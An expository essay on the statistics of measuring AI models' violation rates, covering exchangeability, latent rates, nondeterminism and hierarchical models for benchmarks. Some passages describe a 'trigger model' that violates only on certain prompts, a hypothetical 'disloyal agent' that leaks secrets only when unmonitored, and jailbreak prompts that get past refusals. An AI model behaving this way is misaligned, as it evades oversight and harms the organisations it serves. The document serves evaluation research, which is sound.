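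A benchmark contains a fixed number of items, N. If we know how many the model gets wrong but not which ones, the results on two items drawn without replacement have a correlation of −1/(N − 1). With thousands of items, this correlation is too small to notice in a single pair, but its effect accumulates over all the pairs. Once all N items are drawn, the negative covariances exactly cancel the variances, so the total number of errors has no uncertainty.

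Most evaluators don't know the total in advance. If p is the share of violations on the full benchmark, the covariance between two items drawn at random is

Var(p) − E[p(1 − p)]/(N − 1).

The first term comes from not knowing p, since a violation on one item is evidence of a higher overall rate. The second comes from drawing without replacement. On a large benchmark, the first usually outweighs the second, unless the evaluator already knows the final score almost exactly.

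Running every item once determines the score for that run of the benchmark, including the effect of any errors in the answer key. To predict how often the model would fail on other prompts, the evaluator must also judge that the benchmark's items and the new prompts belong to one longer exchangeable sequence. Shuffling the items makes their order uninformative, but it doesn't make them resemble prompts outside the benchmark. The benchmark's builders may have preferred difficult items, or the model may have been trained on the published items.

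### From a subset to the full score

In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) studied both kinds of inference on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 test questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. They ran every question on six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with five worked examples in each prompt, and took the model's most probable option as its answer. Because this involves no random sampling of tokens, rerunning a question would add no information, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Accuracy ranged from 45.09 per cent for Qwen3 0.6B to 74.36 per cent for Qwen3 8B.

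The first inference is from n randomly chosen questions to the score on all N. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the two scores differ by no more than

√( (N − n)/(2nN) × ln 40 ).

The bound is the same for every model. To show how cautious it is, the last column of the table gives the errors that random subsets actually produce on the six sets of answers. Each entry is the error that 95 per cent of subsets stay within, for the model with the largest errors.

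| Questions run | Bound (percentage points) | Largest actual 95% error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.51 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.14 | 2.99 |
| 5,000 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

With a subset of 5,000 questions, about 36 per cent of the benchmark, the subset score is within 1.54 points of the full score at least 95 per cent of the time. In practice, fewer than 1 per cent of subset scores differed from the full score by more than 1.54 points.

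The method also works for the gap between two models that answer the same questions. A question can then contribute −1, 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, which doubles the bound to 3.08 points for 5,000 questions. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B are 2.94 points apart on the full benchmark, so the bound does not guarantee that a subset of that size would rank them correctly.

Lin and colleagues derive their bound from infinite exchangeability, but an evaluator can get nearly the same guarantee without it. They quote an inequality that Serfling proved in 1974 for draws without replacement from a fixed population. For 5,000 questions, this inequality also gives a bound of 1.54 points. It holds as long as the evaluator picks the subset at random, whatever the evaluator believes about the model or about questions outside MMLU.

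### From the full score to other questions

The second inference treats MMLU's questions as a sample from a wider range of possible questions and asks how far the score might be from its expected value over that range. Lin and colleagues split the deviation of any score f into two parts:

f − E(f) = [f − E(f | θ)] + [E(f | θ) − E(f)].

The first part is the random variation that remains once θ is known, and the second comes from not knowing θ. Only the first shrinks as the number of questions grows.

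When a subset is compared with the full benchmark, f is the difference between two averages. Both averages have expected value θ, whatever θ is, so their difference has expected value 0 and the second part vanishes. Each question in the subset has weight 1/n − 1/N in the difference and every other question has weight −1/N, so the weights add up to 0. Lin and colleagues show that the variance of the second part is Var(θ) times the square of the sum of the weights. The weights in an ordinary average add up to 1, so all of Var(θ) remains.

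Evaluator B, who thinks rates of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, expects an average score of 0.3. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, the score will almost certainly be close to 0.1 or 0.5, about 0.2 away from what B expects. But whichever rate is true, the score on a random subset of 1,000 items will be close to the full score.

On MMLU the second part is large because accuracy varies widely by subject. Qwen3 8B scores between 45.0 and 93.8 per cent depending on the subject, so a different set of 57 subjects might have given a different average. Lin and colleagues weight the 57 subject scores equally, which gives Qwen3 8B an average of 76.44 per cent. The usual calculation treats all 14,042 answers as independent and gives a margin of ±0.72 points. Fitting a Beta distribution to the subject accuracies in each of MMLU's four broad domains widens the margin to ±4.70 points. Across the six models,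 this method gives margins of 3.29 to 5.26 points, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 from the usual calculation.

Part of the increase comes from the method, because the wider margin uses a worst-case inequality that multiplies its measure of spread by about 2.72 instead of the usual 1.96. A rougher calculation uses 1.96 with the standard deviation of Qwen3 8B's subject scores, which is 12.28 points, and gives a margin of 1.96 × 12.28/√57, or about 3.2 points. That is still more than four times the usual margin, so most of the increase comes from the subjects.

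The wider margins assume that the subjects in each domain are the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. To look for violations of this assumption, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions into two halves 500 times and, within each domain, correlated the subjects' accuracies on the two halves. The average correlations were between 0.66 and 0.95 for every model and domain, so the differences between subjects are stable and not just noise. They also mapped which subjects tend to be easy or hard for the same models, but they treat the map as descriptive because it covers only six models.

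Lin and colleagues say that these checks are not formal tests and that one finite benchmark cannot prove infinite exchangeability. A strongly negative correlation would have been evidence against infinite exchangeability, but positive correlations support it only weakly. The 57 subjects could show the same stable differences if the builders of MMLU had picked them because they were unlike any others. The margin of 4.70 points also leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted Beta distributions and treats the four domains as fixed. It applies to new subjects from those domains if they resemble the old ones, which the evaluator has to judge.

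## What does the latent parameter correspond to in a trained model?

De Finetti's theorem derives θ from an evaluator's beliefs alone. But for a language model with frozen weights and a fixed prompt, θ also corresponds to a property of the system, namely the total probability that the weights and sampling settings give to outputs the grader scores as violations.

### One fixed prompt

In Kher and colleagues' notation, with output probabilities p(y|x) and scores b(y),

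θ(x) = Σ p(y|x) b(y),

where the sum runs over every possible output. Each p(y|x) is a product of token probabilities: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the output.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The model's raw scores for these steps are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and at temperature T the probability of each step is proportional to e^(score/T). Suppose that denying the request is the only violation. Then θ is about 0.019 at temperature 1, 0.079 at temperature 2 and 0.0008 at temperature 0.5, although the weights are the same in all three cases. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the setting that Kher and colleagues used, θ is exactly 0 at each of these temperatures, because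 the other three steps together have more than 90 per cent of the probability and the software never selects denying the request. An evaluator may therefore have a good physical reason to put some prior weight on θ = 0.

Real outputs are much longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens. That is too many terms to add up, so evaluators estimate θ from samples.

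A single term of the sum takes little computation, though. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that one pass through the model gives the probability of any specified output. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can use this to find a lower bound on θ. If one known violating answer has probability 0.002, then θ is at least 0.002, even if none of 300 trials produced a violation.

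Once the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment are fixed, the random seed determines the output. If the seed is a 64-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ seeds, and each either leads to a violation or doesn't. If the random-number generator works as intended, θ(x) is very nearly the share of seeds that lead to a violation. A trial with a randomly chosen seed is like a draw from an urn containing all the seeds.

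### Environments, prompts and graders

For an agent, the sum runs over whole sequences of actions and observations. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a difference of a few tokens determines whether the agent looks up an order or escalates the case, so the next call to the model starts from different information. θ therefore also depends on the environment's responses. If those responses come from a live database or website, θ can change between trials even though the weights do not. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recorded tool outputs or snapshots of the environment for tests that need to be repeatable.

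Many evaluations draw a new prompt for each trial. If the prompts come from a distribution D, the parameter is the average of θ(x) over D. Suppose a model violates in 10 per cent of trials on harmful requests and never on harmless ones. On a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, θ is 0.05. Among ordinary users who send one harmful request in a thousand, θ is 0.0001. Both figures describe the same model, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without the distribution of prompts.

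A noisy grader changes the parameter again. Suppose the grader catches a share s of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of clean outputs. The rate of recorded violations is then

sθ + f(1 − θ).

With s = 0.9, f = 0.02 and a true rate of 0.01, the recorded rate is 0.0288, nearly three times the true one. A system that never violates would still have a recorded rate of 0.02, or about six falsely recorded violations in 300 trials. More trials would only estimate the recorded rate more precisely. To recover the true rate, the evaluator has to measure s and f separately, for example by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions.

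### Temperature zero

Temperature 0 involves no random draws, so a fixed prompt should have only one output. θ(x) is then either 0 or 1, and a single trial should show which. If θ can only be 0 or 1 and has mean m, its variance is m(1 − m), so the earlier formula gives a correlation of 1 between trials, as expected.

In practice, the outputs of models on shared servers still vary at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

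The variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The effect on the model's scores is tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. The texts then differ at that token, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

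When Thinking Machines Lab used routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines, compared with 26 seconds normally. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) repeats the diagnosis and notes that serving software has begun to adopt the fix.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the most likely token. They ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in batches of 32, and 62 of 32,640 next-token choices changed. All 62 were among the 4.3 per cent of choices in which the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. In another test, batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same statistics. Nagisettygari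 and Sindiramutty therefore describe the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than random noise.

At temperature 0, θ(x) is the share of trials in which the server follows a path that leads to a violation. If "New York City" had counted as a violation, the estimate from the Feynman experiment would have been 0.8 per cent. That figure depends on the server's traffic as well as on the model, so it might have been different at a quieter hour.

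Evaluators cannot always set the temperature to 0. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. The rate for such a model is its rate under the sampling settings its developer chose.

### A fixed composition that the evaluator doesn't know

A frozen model's violation rate is the share of seeds that lead to a violation, and it is fixed, like the composition of Fortini and Petrone's urn. The mixing distribution μ is spread over many values of θ because the evaluator doesn't know that rate.

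Variation from trial to trial is already part of θ, and μ covers only the evaluator's uncertainty about θ. Suppose a company has two versions of a system, with violation rates of 0.1 and 0.5. If its server picks one with equal probability for each trial, the trials are independent and each has a violation probability of 0.3. Someone who knows this should have the same beliefs as evaluator A, who was certain of the rate and learned nothing from the results. Evaluator B's beliefs fit a company that uses one version for every trial without telling B which.

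The spread of μ also shrinks as the evaluator learns, even though the model does not change. An evaluator who starts with a uniform prior has a posterior standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points after 6 violations in 200 trials, and about 0.12 points after 600 in 20,000.

Occasionally the version is chosen at random. For example, if the company tosses a coin once to choose the version for the whole test, everyone who knows about the toss has the same reason to start with B's prior.

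The spread of θ(x) across prompts is a property of the model, unlike μ. The two are easy to confuse because a Beta distribution can describe either. Repeated trials of one prompt narrow μ for that prompt but don't change the differences between prompts.

### Two models that violate in 1 per cent of trials

Two models can have the same overall violation rate but distribute their violations differently across prompts. One, the scattered model, has a 1 per cent chance of a violation on every prompt, independently in each trial. The other, the trigger model, always produces a violation on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the others.

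Suppose an evaluator draws prompts at random from a very large collection and runs each one once. With either model, each run produces a violation with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A record of n trials with s violations therefore has probability 0.01^s × 0.99^(n−s) under both models, so Bayes' rule leaves the evaluator's odds between them unchanged, however many trials are run.

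Rerunning a prompt that produced a violation can distinguish the two models. The trigger model is certain to violate again, so a rerun without a violation rules it out. The scattered model violates again with probability 0.01, so if the evaluator began with even odds, a second violation raises the probability of the trigger model to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

| Test | Scattered model | Trigger model |
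|---|---|---|
| Violation on a new, randomly drawn prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Violation when rerunning a prompt that produced one | 0.01 | 1 |
| Violation when rerunning a prompt that was clean | 0.01 | 0 |
| At least one violation on 100 different prompts, run once each | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| At least one violation in 100 runs of one randomly drawn prompt | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Rerunning clean prompts is much less efficient. A violation would rule out the trigger model, but the scattered model produces one in only 1 rerun in 100. A hundred reruns without a violation would favour the trigger model by odds of less than 3 to 1. The evaluator does better to find a violation first and rerun that prompt. With either model, 300 randomly drawn prompts produce at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time.

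An evaluator can also run every prompt twice. The probability of two violations on the same prompt is the average of θ(x)², which is 0.0001 for the scattered model and 0.01 for the trigger model. Among 1,000 prompts, the expected number that produce violations both times is 0.1 for the scattered model and 10 for the trigger model. The correlation between two trials of one randomly drawn prompt is again the variance of the rate divided by m(1 − m), which is 0 for the scattered model and 1 for the trigger model. Here the variance measures how much the rate differs between prompts, so it depends on the model and the collection of prompts, not on what the evaluator believes.

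Lowering the temperature to 0 could also distinguish the models. The trigger model's rate stays at 1 per cent, because every output it can produce on a triggering prompt is a violation. The scattered model's rate falls to 0 if its output at temperature 0 is clean on every prompt. In that case, a test at temperature 0 might miss violations that users encounter at a higher temperature.

The difference also matters after release. When only certain prompts trigger violations, someone who finds one can produce the violation at will, but the developer can look for whatever those prompts have in common. The scattered model has no special prompt to find or block, and a user who sends it any prompt 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation.

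Jones and colleagues use separate measures for these risks. They call θ(x) the elicitation probability of query x. Their aggregate risk is the probability of at least one violation when each of n queries runs once, and it is the same for both models. Their behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this share is 0 for the scattered model and 1 per cent for the trigger model.

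In real models, the rate varies across queries. Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Many queries had a probability of eliciting the instructions that was above 0 but below 1 per cent. The highest probability in a set of queries grew predictably with the size of the set, so they could extrapolate it to larger sets from the ten highest values in a small sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

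The method works only if the values in the small sample show some gradation. It would usually fail for a model that always violated on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on any other. A sample of 900 queries would contain no triggering prompt about 91 per cent of the time, in which case the ten highest values would all be 0.

### Three readings of θ

Philosophers disagree about what an unknown chance is, and therefore about what θ is. Berkovitz writes in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti rejected the idea that a person's probabilities are guesses about objective ones, and assigned probabilities only to events that someone can verify. Someone can verify the score of the next trial but not the share of violations in an endless run. On this reading, "θ is probably below 1 per cent" is shorthand for what an evaluator expects from future trials. Fortini and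 Petrone likewise describe parameters as a tool for predicting from past observations. They warn that the usual wording, in which observations come from an unknown distribution, may misleadingly suggest that a true distribution exists.

Critics often complain that this makes probability arbitrary. Berkovitz replies that de Finetti expected people to form their probabilities by rigorous judgement from all the available information. By that standard, an evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities but ignores them is at fault, even if the resulting probabilities are coherent.

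On the propensity reading, θ is a real tendency of the system to produce violations under the test conditions, much as fragility is a real property of a glass. This reading easily explains why two laboratories that test copies of the same model get similar rates, and why an evaluator can be wrong about θ.

A frozen model's weights and settings determine θ, and together with the seed they also determine each output. Someone with enough computing power could work out θ without running any trials. Schwarz objects to treating chances as basic facts because nothing would connect them to the outcomes, but this objection has little force here because the connection between θ and the outputs is known.

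Reading θ as a propensity raises a different difficulty. Once the seed is chosen, the output is determined, so the chance of a violation is 0 or 1. A value in between can describe the system's tendency only if the stated conditions leave the seed unspecified. An evaluator who calls θ a propensity therefore has to say which details of a trial are part of the conditions and which may vary.

Schwarz's own proposal keeps de Finetti's mathematics but allows genuine beliefs about chance. He calls it quasi-realist, because it preserves ordinary talk about chances without treating them as basic features of the world. He builds it up in stages:

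1. The mixing distribution counts as the person's beliefs about the chance.
2. Multiplying μ by the probability of the outcomes at each rate gives beliefs about rates and outcomes together. Evaluator B, for instance, can give probability ½ × 0.5³, or 0.0625, to the claim that the rate is 0.5 and the next three trials will be clean.
3. People can assert claims about chances and call them true or false. To say that a model is prone to violations is to express an expectation of many violations that a few clean trials would hardly change.
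4. An optional last stage adds an objective standard for priors, so that a person with a bizarre prior is mistaken about the chances and does not merely have different ones.

Even without the last stage, Schwarz's account rejects the claim that changing our beliefs about a chance would change the chance, so an evaluator can say that the model's rate would be the same if nobody had tested it. Schwarz also conjectures that chances seem so real to us because the brain stores its expectations in a compressed form, much as a Beta distribution does. Storing a separate probability for every possible record of 50 coin tosses would require more than a quadrillion numbers, whereas a Beta distribution requires two.

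### Which reading suits a frozen model?

Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, notes that de Finetti contrasted a biased coin with draws from an urn of unknown composition. The difference seems to be that the share of each kind of ball in the urn is "an objective fact which can be directly verified". The coin has no such contents to check, and de Finetti found the idea of a "fixed but unknown probability" nebulous.

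A frozen model with a fixed prompt, settings and hardware is like the urn. Its seeds form a finite list, and there is a fact about what each would produce. Checking every 64-bit seed would take about 585,000 years at a million trials per second, but θ is still well defined. An evaluator can be uncertain about θ in the same way as about the number of marked balls in an urn, without believing in a basic physical chance.

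Being able to copy and reset a model strengthens the comparison. A coin may wear down and a human subject may remember earlier trials, but a frozen model can start every trial from the same state. Two laboratories with identical copies, the same prompt and the same settings are estimating the same underlying rate, so they can pool their trials. If their observed rates are very different, they can look for a difference in the software, the grader or the hardware.

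The comparison is weaker for an agent that will handle next month's requests using live search results. The future prompts and web pages don't form a fixed list that an evaluator could sample from, and some may depend on what the agent does. Here θ is better read as de Finetti read it, as a way of organising expectations about outcomes. Schwarz's version has the practical advantage that colleagues can still discuss the agent's rate and argue about who is right.

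All three readings give the same predictions from the same μ and the same record, but they differ in what could settle a disagreement about θ. Evaluators can examine the token probabilities as well as the outcomes if θ concerns a fixed prompt, but if it concerns future use by the public, they have to argue about which past trials resemble the future cases.

### Same disposition, different goals

Under any of these readings, θ describes a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, but does not identify the cause of the behaviour. For example, if three office agents each send confidential material outside the company in 1 per cent of test tasks, that rate does not show whether they do so for the same reason.

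- The careless agent has the goal of helping its employer, but it misclassifies some confidential files as public.
- The disloyal agent has the goal of passing secrets to a competitor. It acts on this only when it finds no sign of monitoring, which is the case in 1 test task out of 100.
- The erratic agent has no goal that favours leaks. Occasionally the software draws an unlikely token in the address line, and an ordinary email goes to the wrong person.

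With one run on each randomly drawn task, all three agents have a θ of 0.01. Changing the conditions could make their rates differ. Clearer labels on the files would lower the careless agent's rate, removing every sign of monitoring would raise the disloyal agent's rate to 1, and a lower temperature would probably reduce the erratic agent's rate. Each change creates new conditions with their own θ. The evaluator cannot predict the new rate from the original trials without an assumption about the cause, and that assumption has to come from outside those trials.

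The rate can also change while the goal stays the same. If the company blocks all outgoing email, the disloyal agent's θ for this violation drops to 0, although the agent still has the goal of passing on secrets. Similarly, in the customer-support example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increased the rate about a hundredfold with the same weights.

Labels for behaviour can obscure this distinction. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models choose what they call power-seeking actions. These are forecasts of the probability of certain outputs, which a model might produce because it has a goal of gaining power, because it is imitating a character in its training data, or because the prompt makes the action look useful for an ordinary task.

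Differences between runs also do not show that the model's goal has changed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that, under controlled conditions, a standard model computes the same token probabilities from the same text every time. The variation enters when the software draws a token, not because the model chooses at random between hidden lines of reasoning. The disloyal agent could therefore leak a file in one trial and not in another while its weights, and any goal they encode, stay the same.

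## When must trials be sorted into groups?

Evaluators must sort trials into groups when knowing a trial's group would change their prediction of its outcome. Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same harmful request 100 times in English and 100 times in Swahili, and the model complies 6 times, always in Swahili. If the evaluator judged all 200 trials exchangeable, they would have to predict the same compliance rate for both languages. An evaluator who suspects that the model's safety training works less well in Swahili would reject that prediction, but may still think the order of the Swahili trials is irrelevant.

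### De Finetti's condition

De Finetti dealt with such cases in a 1938 paper, published in English as *On the condition of partial exchangeability*. He divided trials into types and judged trials exchangeable only with others of the same type. Fortini and Petrone quote several of his examples, including tosses of different coins, and tosses of one coin by two people or at different temperatures.

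Under partial exchangeability, the probability of the record stays the same if we reorder outcomes within a group, but may change if we swap outcomes between groups. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where pupils may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools.

De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. Suppose there are M groups, that group j has sⱼ violations in nⱼ trials, and that each group could continue without end. Then the probability of the record is

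∫ θ₁^s₁ (1 − θ₁)^(n₁−s₁) × … × θ_M^s_M (1 − θ_M)^(n_M−s_M) dμ(θ₁, …, θ_M).

Each group has its own latent rate, and μ is now a joint prior, a single distribution over all combinations of rates. Someone who knew every rate would treat all the trials as independent. The evaluator has to keep one count for each group (0 for English and 6 for Swahili) instead of a single total.

The joint prior determines how much a result in one group changes the prediction for another. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti saw partial exchangeability as a type of reasoning by analogy, with the prior expressing how strong the analogy is. In a passage quoted in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021), he calls full exchangeability "a limiting case".

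### How much one group reveals about another

De Finetti gives the example of tossing two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, a person may judge all the tosses exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses of one may have no effect on predictions for the other. If they look almost alike, the tosses of one still affect predictions for the other, but less directly.

In the language example, the evaluator might give θ for English and θ for Swahili independent uniform priors. Laplace's rule then applies to each group separately and gives a violation probability of 1/102 for the next English run and 7/102 for the next Swahili run. If the evaluator is instead certain that the two θs are identical, all 200 trials are exchangeable and both probabilities are 7/202. *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Catalano, Lavenant and Mascari, 2025) describes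 the first case as no borrowing of information between groups and the second as maximal borrowing.

An evaluator who is unsure whether language matters could give each case a probability of one half. The predictions then fall in between.

| Joint prior | Violation in next English run | Violation in next Swahili run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent θs | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Even chance of either | 2.0% | 5.4% |
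| Identical θs | 3.5% | 3.5% |

In the middle row, the evaluator also learns whether the languages differ. The record is about 1.36 times as probable with independent rates as with a shared one, so the probability of independent rates rises from 50 to 58 per cent. The split of 0 and 6 doesn't raise it further because two rates drawn separately from a uniform prior would rarely both be this low, which favours a shared rate.

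With more than two groups, evaluators usually use a hierarchical model, in which each group's rate comes from a common distribution with unknown parameters. For example, each θⱼ might come from a Beta(a, b) distribution, with a further prior over a and b. Results from one group are evidence about a and b, and therefore about every other group. If a and b were known, the rates would be independent, and results from one group would not be evidence about another. The groups' rates are close together if a + b is large and may be far apart if it is small. Since the data are evidence about a + b, they help to determine how much one group's results should affect the estimates for the others.

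This kind of model also requires the judgement that the groups are exchangeable with one another. Fortini and Petrone compare two sets of clinical trials. In one, several hospitals give patients the same treatment, so the hospital labels may carry no information. In the other, each hospital uses a different dose, so the labels matter, and the prior should make the rates more alike for hospitals with similar doses. An evaluator who tests a model at several temperatures is in the second situation, because the rate at 0.6 is probably a better guide to the rate at 0.7 than to the rate at 1.5.

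Borrowing information from other groups matters most for groups with few trials of their own. Catalano and colleagues show this with normally distributed measurements instead of binary outcomes. Suppose the prior correlation between two group means is 0.9, and the prior variance of each mean equals the variance of single measurements within a group. The correlation between the means falls to about 0.31 after 10 measurements in each group, and to 0.045 after 100 in each. A prompt that nobody has tried is a group with no trials, and de Finetti noted that all the information about a new type of trial is indirect.

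### One group for each prompt

Kher and colleagues treat every prompt as a separate group. They give each prompt's rate an independent Beta prior and update it using only that prompt's runs. They then draw many sets of rates from the posteriors to get a distribution for any summary, such as the average rate, the lowest rate or the number of prompts whose rate is above a threshold.

They tried this on four benchmarks, counting passes instead of violations, and compared the results with a single run of each prompt at temperature 0. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing the answers of two models, gpt-4o-mini beat gpt-4.1-nano on 41 questions in the single run, which looks like a tie. Repeated runs showed that the models had different strengths, which the overall average had hidden. On 23 questions, gpt-4o-mini won more than 75 per cent of the time, and gpt-4.1-nano did so on about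 20 others.

On JailbreakBench, gpt-4o-mini refused most of the 100 harmful prompts more than 95 per cent of the time. But the posterior probability was 0.9 that it refused at least one prompt less than 2 per cent of the time, and anyone who found such a prompt could almost always get a harmful answer.

The other two benchmarks tested agents. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, gpt-5.4-mini failed 4 of 15 tasks in the single run. It completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 sampled runs, so a single failure was weak evidence that a task was too hard. On 27 GAIA questions, gpt-5.4-nano answered 17 correctly in the single run, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6. Kher and colleagues conclude that a single run overstates reliability. Comparing 17 with 6 exaggerates the problem, because one correct answer does not imply a pass rate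 above 0.9. It is fairer to compare the averages, which were 63 per cent for the single run and about 54 per cent for the posterior.

Separate rates also help an evaluator decide which prompt to run next. Kher and colleagues choose the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many rates exceed the threshold. On the two agent benchmarks, this needed 43 to 44 per cent fewer runs than working through the prompts in turn. On JailbreakBench, it did not reduce the number of runs at a threshold of 0.95, because most prompts had refusal rates so close to the threshold that each needed many runs. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, it needed at least 54 per cent fewer runs.

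With independent priors, however, results on one prompt don't change the estimate for another. Suppose an evaluator runs 99 harmful prompts 50 times each without a violation. If the priors are independent and uniform, the probability of a violation on the first run of a hundredth prompt is still 0.5. These priors also overstate the worst case. If all 100 prompts have 50 clean runs each, the priors still imply about even odds that some prompt has a violation rate above 9 per cent, because each prompt's posterior separately allows for the possibility that its clean runs were luck. A hierarchical model would pool the runs across prompts and give lower figures for both. Kher and colleagues name the independence of prompts as a limitation and suggest hierarchical modelling as future work.

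*Beyond the Singular* (2025) takes the hierarchical approach, treating each prompt's success rate as a draw from a distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. If a benchmark has N prompts and the evaluator runs each one k times, this model implies that the variance of the score, as an estimate of m, is

[σ² + (m(1 − m) − σ²)/k] / N.

More runs of each prompt shrink only the second term. Suppose m is 0.5 and σ² is 0.2, so most prompts succeed nearly always or nearly never. One run of each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, and ten runs of each reduce it only to 4.5. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different prompts would reduce it to 1.6. Repeated runs help measure performance on particular prompts, but they cannot replace new prompts when the aim is to predict performance on others.

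Even different prompts may not provide separate evidence. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska et al., 2024) found that models' performance is correlated across prompts, partly because some prompts have similar meanings, and that allowing for these correlations can change the ranking of models on major benchmarks. A thousand prompts that paraphrase fifty requests may give an evaluator little more information than one prompt for each request.

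### More variation than the binomial predicts

If n trials are independent and share one known rate p, the number of violations has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p). If instead the rate differs from group to group and p is its average, the number of violations in one group has variance

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. If the rates have a Beta distribution, the count has a Beta-binomial distribution. For 10 trials with an average rate of one half, the binomial gives a standard deviation of 1.6 violations. If the groups' rates are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, ρ is 1/3 and the standard deviation doubles to 3.2. Statisticians call variation beyond the binomial overdispersion.

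In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (ICML 2026), Buran and Čadek looked for overdispersion in results on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. They began with a Rasch model, which sets the log-odds of success equal to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and so already accounts for some tasks being harder than others. A Beta-binomial version with one extra parameter for overdispersion still fitted both benchmarks markedly better than the binomial version.

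Results may be overdispersed because some agents are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, in ways that one ability score cannot capture, or because runs of the same task share a server or a website and so succeed and fail together. A single overdispersion parameter cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) reports the same pattern for AI tools that look for known security flaws in software. The Beta-binomial version of the Rasch model predicted held-out results better than the binomial version by 155 units of log probability, with a standard error of about 21. Adding a parameter that let flaws differ in how well they separate strong tools from weak ones made no clear difference.

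Buran and Čadek found that the better model hardly changed the ranking of agents (the correlation between the rankings was at least 0.995). But the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty, which matters when two agents have similar scores or when an evaluator has to show that a violation rate is below some limit.

Graders that are language models have the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines repeated judgements of the same answers by such a grader. These judgements are strongly correlated, so ten of them may give little more information than one. A binomial model that ignored the correlation gave intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers, but none of the intervals, across 42 settings, contained the value calculated from human labels. A Beta-binomial model, which allows for the correlation, gave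 intervals about twelve times as wide on a benchmark called VerifyBench. These contained the human value in about 90 per cent of settings there, but in only 57 per cent on a harder version of the benchmark.

### Groups within groups

Trials are often grouped at several levels, with prompts the lowest. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as repeated runs of questions, with questions grouped into benchmarks and benchmarks into domains such as coding and reasoning. Its software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, fits hierarchical models to such data. These models shrink each group's estimate towards the average of the larger group it belongs to, most strongly when the group has few trials.

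In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging over all the answers gives about 78 per cent, because there are more than five times as many reasoning questions. A hierarchical model built to count the two domains equally puts overall performance midway between them, at roughly two thirds, with a wide interval. Neither figure is suitable for someone who plans to use Claude only for coding.

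The priors in this example strongly favour similar success rates across domains. For rates near one half, they give a probability of only about 5 per cent that the standard deviation between domains exceeds 5 percentage points. Thousands of answers easily outweighed these priors, and the estimates ended up 37 points apart. With ten answers in each domain, the same priors would have made the two estimates almost equal. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the priors imply before fitting a model, which matters most in the small evaluations they designed their method for.

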